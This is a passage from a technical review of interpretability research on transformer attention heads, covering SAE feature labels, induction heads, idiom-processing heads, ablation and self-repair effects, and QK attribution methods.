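The researchers tested the weight shares on head 6.9, a known induction head. They found 158 features with at least half of their weight in this head. If such a feature predicts "board" by induction, it should be inactive at "chalk" the first time "chalkboard" appears and active at "chalk" when the word appears again. For each feature, they took the token it promoted most and checked this pattern in 200 texts. According to *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, 117 of the 158 features followed the pattern at least 60 per cent of the time. None of the comparison features, which had less than a fifth of their weight in head 6.9, did so.

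The researchers examined one "board" feature more closely, in a model with only two layers. The model confidently predicted "board" at the end of "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but the feature was inactive. It became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. This suggests that "predicts board" is too broad a description, and "predicts board because it followed this word before" is closer. High activations fitted the second description well, but many low activations did not. The researchers attribute this partly to their automatic check, which missed inexact repetitions, and partly to the SAE having too few features.

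### The catalogue

Robert Krzyzanowski inspected the heads of GPT-2 small by hand. For each head, he took the ten features with the largest weight share and looked for what they had in common. For each feature, he could see the texts that activated it most, a sample of weaker activations, the earlier tokens that contributed most, and the next tokens it promoted. He mostly did not know which heads other researchers had studied.

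| Head | What its top features have in common |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The token "of" (the top six features) |
| 2.3 | Short phrases after words such as "both", "every" or "before" |
| 7.9 | Reasoning and justification: "of which", "just because", "we believe", "in fact" |
| 8.1 | Copying an earlier preposition |
| 8.5 | Compound phrases: "either A or B", "neither C nor D", "not only" |
| 10.5 | Counterfactuals and tense: "if", "since", "would", "until" |

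The label for head 8.1 describes both what the head responds to and what it promotes. In all ten features, the main contribution comes from an earlier preposition, and the feature promotes the same preposition. The label for head 7.9 is looser. It fits eight of the ten features, and phrases like "of which" and "in fact" often have nothing to do with justification. The phrases might belong together for a grammatical reason instead.

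Head 8.5 has a label precise enough to test with new sentences, but the ranking of its features is among the less reliable. The researchers compared weight shares with a measure based on direct feature attribution and found that the two usually gave similar rankings, but they name head 8.5 as an exception for which the second measure might have worked better. Someone who used that measure might have read a different ten features and written a different label.

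The kind of feature changes with depth. In layers 0 to 3, most features respond to single tokens, to pairs such as "S" and the letters after it, or to particular verbs and names. More complex grammar appears from layer 4, and induction is prominent in layers 5 and 6. The phrase-like labels are most common in layers 7 to 10. Layer 9 has some of the most abstract features, including a group about actions involving eyes. In layer 11, the features are mostly grammatical adjustments and word pairs again. The early features are consistent with the limits on what first-layer heads can read. A few early heads do have features for longer stretches of text, such as headlines and lists, but a head can detect these from individual tokens typical of them.

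The catalogue agrees with much of what other researchers had found. All ten features of head 6.9 concern induction, and the features of head 9.9 mostly copy names. Vig and Belinkov found that head 10.10 links acronyms to their expansions, and it has ten features for completing capital letters. This agreement is encouraging because the inspection was mostly blind, but less so for the general families of features, since the researchers knew which families earlier work had described. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* warns that these families are probably overrepresented and that many other behaviours, like the one for "and a half", may have gone unnoticed.

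### Counting the functions of a head

Krzyzanowski also judged whether each head's ten features belonged together.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Neither one group nor two | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first row. They treat the 14 heads in that row only as candidates for having one function. Two unrelated features are enough to show that a head does at least two things, but ten related features don't show that it does only one, because the next feature may be unrelated.

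Suppose a second function accounts for a tenth of the features that depend mainly on a head. A random sample of ten features would include none of these about 35 per cent of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Choosing the ten features in which the head has the largest share could make a miss more likely. If several other heads also perform the second function, the head has only a modest share of those features, and they may not rank in its top ten.

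Head 10.10 may be an example. Its ten related features make it look as if it has one function, but Wang and colleagues found that it also copies names when the usual name-copying heads are missing. Its label does not include name copying. The researchers noticed that several heads involved in that task had no features reflecting it, and they suggest that it may not be those heads' main function.

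The evidence that some heads have several functions also has weaknesses. Head 5.10 has ten features that each respond to a certain subject and promote words related to it. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because the subjects were unrelated, but "promotes words related to the subject of the text" would cover all ten. An SAE may likewise learn one feature for every token that an induction head can copy, but such a head would not normally be described as having hundreds of functions.

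Every head also gets a top ten, even if other heads write most of each feature in it. Head 1.8, for example, has only a very weak share of the features behind its label. Unrelated features in such a list may be better evidence about the other heads than about the head being labelled. Kissane and colleagues call their figure of 90 per cent a lower bound, but that holds only if every head they counted as polysemantic really is. They accept that they may have missed some heads with one function because they didn't see what the features had in common. The true figure could therefore be lower, though it seems likely that a large majority of heads are polysemantic. Head 1.4 of the four-layer model provides separate evidence that polysemantic heads exist.

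### Integers and links in head 10.2

Head 10.2 had features for two seemingly unrelated tasks. One was copying an integer from earlier in the text, as in a series of captions that begin "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8". The other was completing web addresses. To check this without the SAE, the researchers wrote prompts for each task. The integer prompts contained a noun and a digit, some filler text, and then the same noun and digit again. The web address prompts contained a shortened Twitter link ending in a random code. The researchers set the output of each layer-10 head to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the repeated digit or the code.

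Removing head 10.2 hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer. The digit appears earlier in the text, so a copying head could supply it. A random code appears only once, so the head presumably helps by favouring the kinds of characters such codes contain. "Copies integers" is therefore too narrow a description. The ablation does not rule out a single broad function, perhaps helping with strings that are not words, but it does show that the head matters in both of the contexts its features suggested.

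For some other heads, the researchers searched ordinary web text for examples of the behaviour they expected. The results were messier, and the researchers say their first labels were often too broad. For example, they might label a head "succession", meaning it continues any ordered series, when it continues only series of integers. A search based on the broad label would also find "Monday, Tuesday", where the head does nothing. Their constructed prompts partly avoided this problem by testing a narrower behaviour.

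### Two induction heads in layer 5

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and it was not clear why a model would need both. Each has a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the strongest example for head 5.1, four tokens matched the earlier passage: a full stop, an opening quotation mark, "Stop" and "victim". In most examples for head 5.5, only the last token matched. This suggested that head 5.1 needs a longer run of matching tokens, or matching prefix, than head 5.5.

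The researchers tested the idea with an induction score, the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would copy. On sequences of random tokens, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with a one-token prefix. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with a one-token prefix but more than 0.7 with longer ones.

They then collected real passages of the form "A B C ... A B", where C should come next, and replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched the earlier text.

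| Head | Induction score after shortening the prefix to one token |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.05 (down from 0.55) |
| 5.5 | 0.43 |

Head 5.1 almost stopped attending to C, although B, the current token, had not changed. On the random sequences, its contribution to the correct token's logit also grew sharply with prefix length, while head 5.5's stayed about the same. The researchers then looked at a random sample of training text for places where either head gave at least 0.3 of its attention to a token other than the first. In those places, head 5.1 was mostly completing longer repetitions, while head 5.5 was mostly completing repetitions of a single token.

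The results of four tests that did not use the SAE were all consistent with this description, which is strong support for one that began with a few top examples. The description also distinguishes two heads that the label "induction head" alone would not: head 5.1 responds to a repeated phrase of any wording, while a repeated word is enough for head 5.5.

### The word "and" in sentences about two people

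Kissane and colleagues used the same SAEs to study the sentences about Mary and John, in which John's name is repeated and "Mary" should come next. Earlier work had shown that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not exactly what the signal was. Hundreds of features in layer 5 were active at the second "John" in at least one sentence. They removed these features one at a time, and the model's preference for "Mary" clearly weakened in only three cases. All three features seemed to mark a repeated token that had earlier come just before or just after "and".

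To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from an altered sentence. In one test, they changed the names and added filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, measured against setting these outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43 per cent.

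Replacing a single conjunction therefore had a larger effect than using new names and positions. But 43 per cent is still well above zero, which doesn't fit the researchers' proposal that position relative to "and" was the whole signal. The model may treat "alongside" partly like "and", or the outputs may contain other useful information. Results for other replacements ranged from 29 per cent for "including" to 68 per cent for "plus".

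### A label that cannot be tested

Public collections of features contain many labels that nobody has tested in this way. For example, Neuronpedia gives a feature from layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B the machine-written description "attends to notable phrases followed by tokens related to specific concepts or categories". Almost any phrase could count as notable, and almost any word is related to some concept, so it is hard to think of a text that would prove the description wrong.

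The rest of the entry does little to clarify the description. The feature's weight is spread over all eight heads in the layer, with shares from 0.03 to 0.23, where an even split would give each head 0.125, so "attends" does not refer to any particular head. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "voglio" (Italian for "I want"), "übrigens" (German for "by the way") and "Coff". The page lists no example texts, although it reports that the feature is active on about 0.9 per cent of tokens. The feature may have a clear meaning that the description misses, or several heads may write it together for a purpose that no short phrase captures.

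Other labels are much more usable. Neuronpedia gives two descriptions of a feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "references to large amounts or scales", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to vastness", particularly in numbers, quantities or scope. The descriptions broadly agree, but that is weak evidence that they are right, since the same examples may have misled both models. Either description could also be wrong about a specific sentence.

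### Naming heads by the words they write

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes heads by their output vocabulary. Its method needs no SAE because it uses directions the model already has. A model computes logits by comparing the residual stream with one vector for each vocabulary token. The method searches for a small set of these vectors that together reproduce a head's output over many texts.

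They collect the head's outputs in a matrix $H$, with one row per text, and put the token vectors in a matrix $D$. They then look for coefficients $W$, mostly zero, such that $H \approx WD$. The procedure first picks the token vector that matches the outputs most strongly across all the texts. It fits the outputs with that vector, subtracts the result, and picks the vector that best matches what is left. After each choice, it refits all the chosen vectors together.

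Basile and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. They used trivia questions and averaged each head's output over the tokens of a question. They identified each head by its layer and its number within that layer, and added the names in the second column themselves.

| Head | Name | First five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 18.27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton |
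| 24.20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English |
| 25.14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February |
| 30.28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five |

The lists are more consistent than those from a simpler method that takes the highest-scoring tokens for each text separately. For the "months" head, the simpler method gave "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February".

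Basile and colleagues find heads for a chosen subject by restricting the token vectors to a list of relevant words and ranking heads by how much of their output those vectors explain. They ranked the heads of Mistral-7B using country names and reversed the sign of the outputs of the top eight, 0.8 per cent of the model's heads. Performance fell noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and more gradually on the others. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

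They also worked with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that writes captions for images. Reversing 16 heads chosen for colour words reduced the number of such words in its captions by 82 per cent, while a standard measure of caption quality fell by 9 per cent. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five more than doubled the number of colour words. The second result matters because the list of tokens picked for a head does not show whether the head promotes or suppresses them. The procedure ignores sign when it picks tokens, so a head that suppresses "December" could get the same list as one that promotes it.

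These interventions are good evidence that the chosen groups of heads affect the words in question. But a name like "months" describes what a head writes, while most labels in the GPT-2 small catalogue describe the contexts in which its features are active. This method would not distinguish between two heads that both promote "as", even if one were active after "as early" and the other after "such". Conversely, "justification phrasing" describes where head 7.9 is active, but not which word it will promote. Averaging over a whole question removes the position at which the head wrote each part of its output, which further obscures the context.

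The method also works poorly for heads whose output is meant for other parts of the model. A head that affects where later heads attend need not write along the vectors for vocabulary tokens. The procedure would still return five tokens for it, but together they might explain little of its output. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the words in the list and that a sum of token vectors may not capture everything a head represents. SAE features are more flexible because training can find directions that match no single word. Each feature also has a set of contexts in which it is active and a set of tokens it promotes, so the label for head 8.1 could include both the preposition the head responds to and the one it predicts.

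## Removing heads: evidence from idioms

Idioms are an unusually clear way to test whether a head responds to a phrase. The wording of "kick the bucket" is nearly fixed, and neither "kick" nor "bucket" suggests dying, so a model that continues the sentence as if someone has died must have combined the words. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" fits the literal one. A researcher can remove a head and measure how the model's predictions of these words change.

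Early evidence came from attention patterns. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) reports that in translation models, the words of an idiom attend to one another more when the idiom is figurative than when it is literal. This does not show whether the extra attention affects the model's interpretation. Two later studies tested this by intervening on individual heads.

### Scoring two readings of one sentence

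*Tug-of-war between idiom's figurative and literal meanings in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. It uses 245 idioms that people had rated as easy to read literally, each placed in a sentence like the one above. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative paraphrase of each sentence ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so").

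The researchers then compared the larger model's next-token logits after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the figurative list $C_f$, and the 20 that the literal paraphrase favoured most became the literal list $C_l$. For any sentence $s$, the two scores are the total probabilities that the small model gives to each list:

$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} p(c \mid s) \qquad\qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} p(c \mid s)$$

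They kept the 110 idioms for which the small model scored higher on the figurative list after the idiom and on the matching list after each paraphrase, so the results apply to idioms that the model already tends to process figuratively.

The lists are rough. For "They were up the creek because they were a", the literal list sensibly includes "fishing", "river" and "stream", but the figurative list includes "new", "long" and "small", which have little to do with being in trouble. The two scores are also not independent, because probabilities sum to one. A fall in $F$ must raise the probability of something else, though not necessarily that of the literal list.

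To remove a component, Oh and colleagues replaced its output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. They began with whole layers. Removing all the attention heads in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.36 and raised the literal score by 0.43. Removing any of the first three MLP layers lowered the figurative score by between 0.25 and 0.57. After layer 4, removing attention or MLP layers at those tokens made almost no difference. The literal score may have risen because the embeddings of "kick" and "bucket" stay in the residual stream after the removal, so the model still has the individual words when it can no longer combine them.

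### Twenty heads in Llama 3.2 1B

The researchers next removed heads one at a time and looked for those whose removal lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. They call the top 20 "idiomatic heads". The model has 512 heads in 16 layers, and seven of the idiomatic heads are in layer 0, five in layer 1, six in layer 2 and two in layer 4. They also list 20 "semantic heads", whose removal has the opposite effect.

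The seven heads in layer 0, the first layer, read only individual tokens and their positions. They might carry information about "kick" to the position of "bucket", but they cannot detect that the two words belong to an idiom.

Oh and colleagues copied the activations of the 20 heads, along with those of early MLP layers, from the idiom sentences into the literal paraphrases to test whether these components can produce a figurative reading. They did not remove the 20 heads together, so the experiment does not measure how much of the figurative reading would remain without them. It also cannot separate the heads' contribution from that of the MLPs.

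Further experiments, which removed whole attention layers, help to show what the early heads respond to. The researchers placed each idiom after a sentence that made either the figurative or the literal reading appropriate. Removing early attention layers lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33 in the figurative context and by up to 0.32 in the literal one, so these layers support the figurative reading even when the context makes it wrong. In the literal context, removing attention in layers 3 to 7 instead raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one, so the model seems to use the context to correct the reading in these layers. If the early heads behave like their layers, "active on the words of an idiom" describes them better than "active on figurative language".

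### Changing one word of the idiom

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with eight heads per layer, and examined its internal vectors instead of its predictions. Each test uses three short texts: one with the idiom ("That was a piece of cake"), one with its meaning ("That was easy"), and a corrupted version with one word changed ("That was a slice of cake"). The new word has a similar embedding and literal meaning, but the phrase is no longer an idiom.

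Gomes measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream vectors at the last token of each text. By layer 4, the similarity between the idiom and its stated meaning was about 0.6, while the corrupted versions stayed below about 0.45. The model had apparently combined the idiom's words by then.

To find the heads responsible, Gomes ran the model on the idiom and worked backwards from that layer, one connection at a time. Each connection carried a query, key or value into a head, or a head's output into the stream. He replaced what it carried with the corresponding vector from the corrupted text. If this changed the similarity to the stated meaning by more than a threshold, usually between 0.004 and 0.008, he kept the connection in the circuit. Otherwise he left the replacement in place for the remaining tests. He repeated this with two substitutes for each of two words and merged the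 results, keeping the largest effect for each connection.

Four heads stood out across the eight idioms. Each number is the fall in similarity when Gomes replaced that head's contribution, and a dash means a change of no more than 0.01.

| Idiom | Head 1.2 | Head 1.3 | Head 1.5 | Head 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
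| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

These effects are large relative to the whole gap between the idiom and its corrupted versions, which was only a little over 0.15 for "a piece of cake". Almost all the important attention was at the idiom's last word, mostly in layers 0 to 2, before the figurative meaning appeared in the stream. This suggests that the heads gather the words in one place and that later computation, probably in the MLPs, turns them into a meaning.

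Gomes calls the four "Idiom Heads", with head 2.0 as the clearest example. But the six idioms that involve head 2.0 also share a grammatical pattern of a verb or preposition, then "the" or "your", then a noun. The two idioms that don't involve the head, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science", lack this pattern. The head might therefore link nouns to the verbs and prepositions that govern them, in idioms and elsewhere. Grammar cannot be the whole explanation, because the corrupted versions usually keep the same grammar and still change the result.

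### One idiom head or a store of phrases

If head 2.0 recognised idioms in general, its queries and keys might share a direction that marks a word as part of an idiom. The verb from one idiom would then match the noun from another fairly well. Gomes tested this on the four idioms of the form "He ___ the ___" by taking the dot product of the query at each noun with the key at each verb.

| Query at | "kicked" | "hit" | "missed" | "faced" |
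|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | **72** | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| "sack" | 14 | **81** | 25 | 44 |
| "boat" | 18 | 6 | **70** | 8 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | **81** |

Each noun matches its own verb best. Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction, shared by its two main words, and that there is no universal idiom direction.

The separation is weaker for some pairs than for others. If these are the raw products, the model divides them by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ before the softmax. In the last row, the difference between 81 and 8 then makes the exponential for "faced" about 96 times that for "kicked". In the first row, the difference between 72 and 50 makes the exponential for "kicked" only about four times that for "hit". Some near-synonyms also match well. Replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" lowers its match with "kicked" from 72 only to an average of 66, while replacing "kicked"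 with "booted" or "punched" lowers it to 28. The verb matters more than the noun in this idiom, but not in all four. In "missed the boat", replacing either word lowers the match from 70 to about 30. In "faced the music", replacing the noun with "musical" or "songs" lowers it from 81 to an average of −3, while replacing the verb lowers it only to 27.

The keys were unlikely to contain a general idiom marker, because at "kicked" the model does not yet have access to "bucket". The query at "bucket" can contain more information. When Gomes changed "the" to "a", head 2.0's attention to "kicked" changed through the query at "bucket", which shows that earlier layers had already added information about the article at that position. He calls this effect "augmented reception", and it makes the head sensitive to the wording of the phrase as well as to the two main words.

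The evidence suggests that the head stores separate phrases rather than applying a single test for idioms. Its QK circuit contains particular pairings, like the entries in a table of skip-trigrams, and an idiom absent from the training data would presumably have no entry. The head's output may still have a common function. If the head always moves the first word to the position of the last one, "brings together the parts of familiar phrases" would describe all six cases. Testing this would require comparing the vectors the head moves in different idioms, but Gomes compared only queries and keys. The measurements also cover just four idioms in one head.

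### What a removal measures

Removing a head can show that it matters for an outcome, but not what it computes. The figurative score would fall whether the head carried information about "kick" to "bucket", marked the phrase as fixed, or weakened the literal reading. Gomes's measurements of queries and keys narrow these possibilities more than the removals do.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the two usual choices, zero and the average over a dataset. Setting the output to zero can produce a residual stream unlike any the model normally has. Using the average reduces that risk but can hide an effect. Oh and colleagues averaged over idiom sentences when they removed layers. If they did the same for heads, removing a head that wrote the same "this is an idiom" vector for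 every idiom would change little, because the head's average would equal its output. The test would then be better at finding heads whose output differs between idioms, and could miss a general idiom head.

Gomes's replacements have a different limitation. A head that responds to "pail" as it does to "bucket" will seem not to use the noun, even though an unrelated noun would change its attention. Less similar replacements would reveal this dependence, but they would also change many components unrelated to the idiom. Gomes restricted the choice of words for this reason and acknowledges that setting the thresholds involved some judgement.

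Even the model's normalisation can change the result. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything the other components wrote slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the change in the correct token's logit, when nothing else reacts, as

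$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the removal. DE is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the correct token's logit without going through other components. Suppose the logit is 15, DE is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds back 0.30.

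Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a late head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when the replacement came from another text, 99 per cent when it was the average, and 100 per cent when it was zero. Replacing another head's output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been helping to predict the token.

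### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing one head may also change what other heads do. Neo and colleagues suggested this as one reason why removing the heads they studied had such small effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole layers. When the researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer had a larger effect and partly compensated.

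*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how badly this can mislead a study that removes heads one at a time. The 2026 paper returns to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, where three heads normally copy the right name and eight known backup heads can take over. The researchers ranked the other 141 heads both by the effect of removing each one from the intact model and by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were missing.

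They scored each ranking by the probability that it would place a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup, which would be 0.50 by chance. The usual test, which ranks heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model, scored 0.60, so it barely distinguishes backup heads from heads with no role in the task. Ranking heads by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94, which makes backup heads easy to find.

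Self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. In the example above, a direct effect of 0.5 disappeared and the logit fell by 0.21, so the self-repair was 0.29. Rushing and Nanda removed heads from Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes predicted better without the head. Rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of it. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the output of earlier components and cancel less of it when a head is missing.

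The word "repair" may wrongly suggest that a head has to detect the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing heads are already coupled in the intact model. On the Mary and John task, it identifies seven heads as counterweights, which push against the heads that promote the right name. When the promoting heads are missing, a counterweight has less to oppose, so its effect weakens and the logit falls less than it otherwise would. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which suppresses tokens that earlier layers favour, would behave this way.

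These measurements do not show how much compensation occurs for idioms, because direct effects capture what a head adds to the logits, and idiom heads in the first few layers probably work mainly by changing what later components receive. Compensation could still make a shared function look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both has a large one. Oh and colleagues removed heads one at a time, so they could miss such a pair altogether. Gomes would usually find one of the two. His replacements accumulate, so once the first head is gone, the second becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. Which one he finds depends on the order of testing.

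### Literal phrases and unrelated text

Calling a head an idiom head implies that it does little for other text. Oh and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, but most of it concerns layers rather than individual heads. When they removed early attention layers, the score for the appropriate reading fell by at most 0.08 for paraphrases, compared with 0.36 for idioms. However, the paraphrase "die" is a single word whose meaning is largely in its embedding, so the model has fewer words to combine than it does for the idiom. A name such as "New York Times" is not figurative, but the model must combine its words too. If removing the same layers disrupted names as much as idioms, the layers would be better described as processing fixed phrases in general.

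For each of the 20 heads, the researchers averaged the output it moves from the idiom's tokens, did the same for the literal paraphrase, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages.

| Set of 20 heads | Average similarity between idiom and literal paraphrase | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Semantic | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The outputs of idiomatic heads change most, which Oh and colleagues take as support for the view that these heads have a specialised role. But the paraphrase contains different words, and heads in early layers receive input close to the word embeddings. Replacing "bucket" with "container" should therefore change their output whether or not an idiom is present. Eighteen of the 20 idiomatic heads are in the first three layers, whereas 14 of the 20 random heads are in layer 5 or above. The semantic heads are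 a fairer comparison because half of them are in the first three layers. Their average change is much closer to that of the idiomatic heads.

Gomes used nearly literal phrases such as "booted the bucket" as the source of replacement values. His results therefore show which connections distinguish an idiom from a close variant, but not how important head 2.0 is to the model's understanding of the variant. The low match between "bucket" and "booted" suggests that the head attends less to the verb in the variant. But "booted the bucket" is a strange phrase, and the head might respond equally well to a common literal one such as "opened the door".

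Neither study reports how its heads behave on unrelated text. Gemma 2 2B has only eight heads per layer, so Gomes expects each to have many roles, and head 2.0 may mostly respond to something other than idioms. Running the model on ordinary text and recording where head 2.0 attends strongly would show what share of its activity involves idioms. Removing the head in a sample of those places, and in literal phrases with the same grammar, would then show whether its effect is greater in idioms.

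## Constructed sentences and traced features in Claude Haiku 3.5

The idiom studies began with a particular kind of phrase and left open what the heads do in other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) began with ordinary text. They examined four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, using an interactive tool of the same name. The tool groups texts by the strongest attention weight a head gives in each, so users can look at moderate and weak examples as well as the strongest ones. The researchers then tested some of their guesses on sentences they wrote themselves, and traced attention scores back to the features that produced them.

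### Attention scores as sums over features

The output features that researchers found in GPT-2 small describe what a head writes, but they do not explain why the head attends to one token and not another. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called this their biggest remaining question about attention. They first tried training new features for queries and keys, pairing each query feature with a single key feature. This method relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, and it was hard to match the real attention patterns without too many features active at once.

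Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead used features trained on the residual stream. Their earlier method for tracing a prediction had treated attention patterns as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally". The earlier method correctly traced this prediction to the first "Sally" but did not explain why the model attended to that token.

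Their new method, QK attribution, starts by writing the residual stream at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ as sums of features:

$$x_i = \sum_m p_m d_m + b + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad x_j = \sum_n r_n d_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $d_m$ and $d_n$ are feature directions, $p_m$ and $r_n$ are the features' activations, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Apart from a scaling factor, the attention score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. Multiplying out the two sums gives

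$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n p_m r_n \left(d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. The term is large and positive if both features are active and the QK circuit matches their directions. It can also be negative, which lowers the score. A researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones.

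A single attention score can have several causes. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the query side interacted with the same feature on the key side. If these two interactions contributed 3 and 2 to the score, and the two cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed 0.1 each, the total would be 5.2. Nearly all of it would come from two separate matches, one for the particular name and one for the type of name.

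The counterpart for the OV circuit, OV attribution, takes the attention weight $a_{ij}$ as given and divides up what the head writes. The contribution of feature $n$ at the attended token to an output feature $t$ at the query position is

$$a_{ij}\; r_n\, p_t \left(d_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_n\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the activation of the output feature.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation for "Sally" by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at that token. They did this only in the QK circuits of the heads most involved (between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads), so the information available for copying stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

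### What the sum leaves out

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, so it doesn't capture how tokens compete for attention. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

The terms containing $\varepsilon$ have no labels, so part of a score may remain unexplained. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes the score depend on information that is not in the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026) derive the same double sum in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and point out another approximation. Their calculation normalises each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream before forming queries and keys.

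Their experiments still suggest that the interactions matter in other models. Using only the weights of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they predicted which features would direct a head in the next layer towards a few specific targets. They then removed these features one at a time, each in the text that activated it most. The median change in the head's attention pattern, measured by KL divergence, ranged from 0.010 to 0.246 across layers. For other features of similar size, it was at most 0.0017. However, these tests used each feature at its strongest, and removing a weakly active feature would presumably change the pattern less.

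Other methods divide up an attention score differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses pairs of weight components. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen. They collect queries and keys that match on this property and others that do not, holding everything else constant. The difference between the two sets isolates the part of the QK circuit that responds to the property, and the rest of the score is unexplained. In small heads trained on an artificial task, swapping the isolated parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. Lee and colleagues warn that the chosen property may not be the unit the model uses. QK attribution does not require choosing a property in advance, but someone still has to label the features.

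### A head that matches line endings

HeadVis gives every head an induction score based on ordinary text. Some heads in the middle layers score well but also attend to tokens that literal copying cannot explain. In a poem near the top of one head's examples, the strongest attention went from "gleam", which the tokenizer splits in two, to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so there was no earlier copy to match.

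Luger and colleagues ran QK attribution from the second half of "gleam" to that line break. The main query-side feature was for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution paired a feature for a line break at the attended token with one for predicting a line break. The head therefore copies as literally as any other induction head but matches inexactly. They found similar heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

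The feature labels refer to sound, but "dream" and "gleam" also share the letters "eam", so this example cannot show whether the head responds to rhyme or spelling. Replacing "dream" with "theme" would keep the rhyme but change the spelling, and a pair such as "bead" and "bread" would share the letters "ead" without rhyming. Luger and colleagues use this head to introduce the tool and do not report such a test.

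### Years, split words and line breaks

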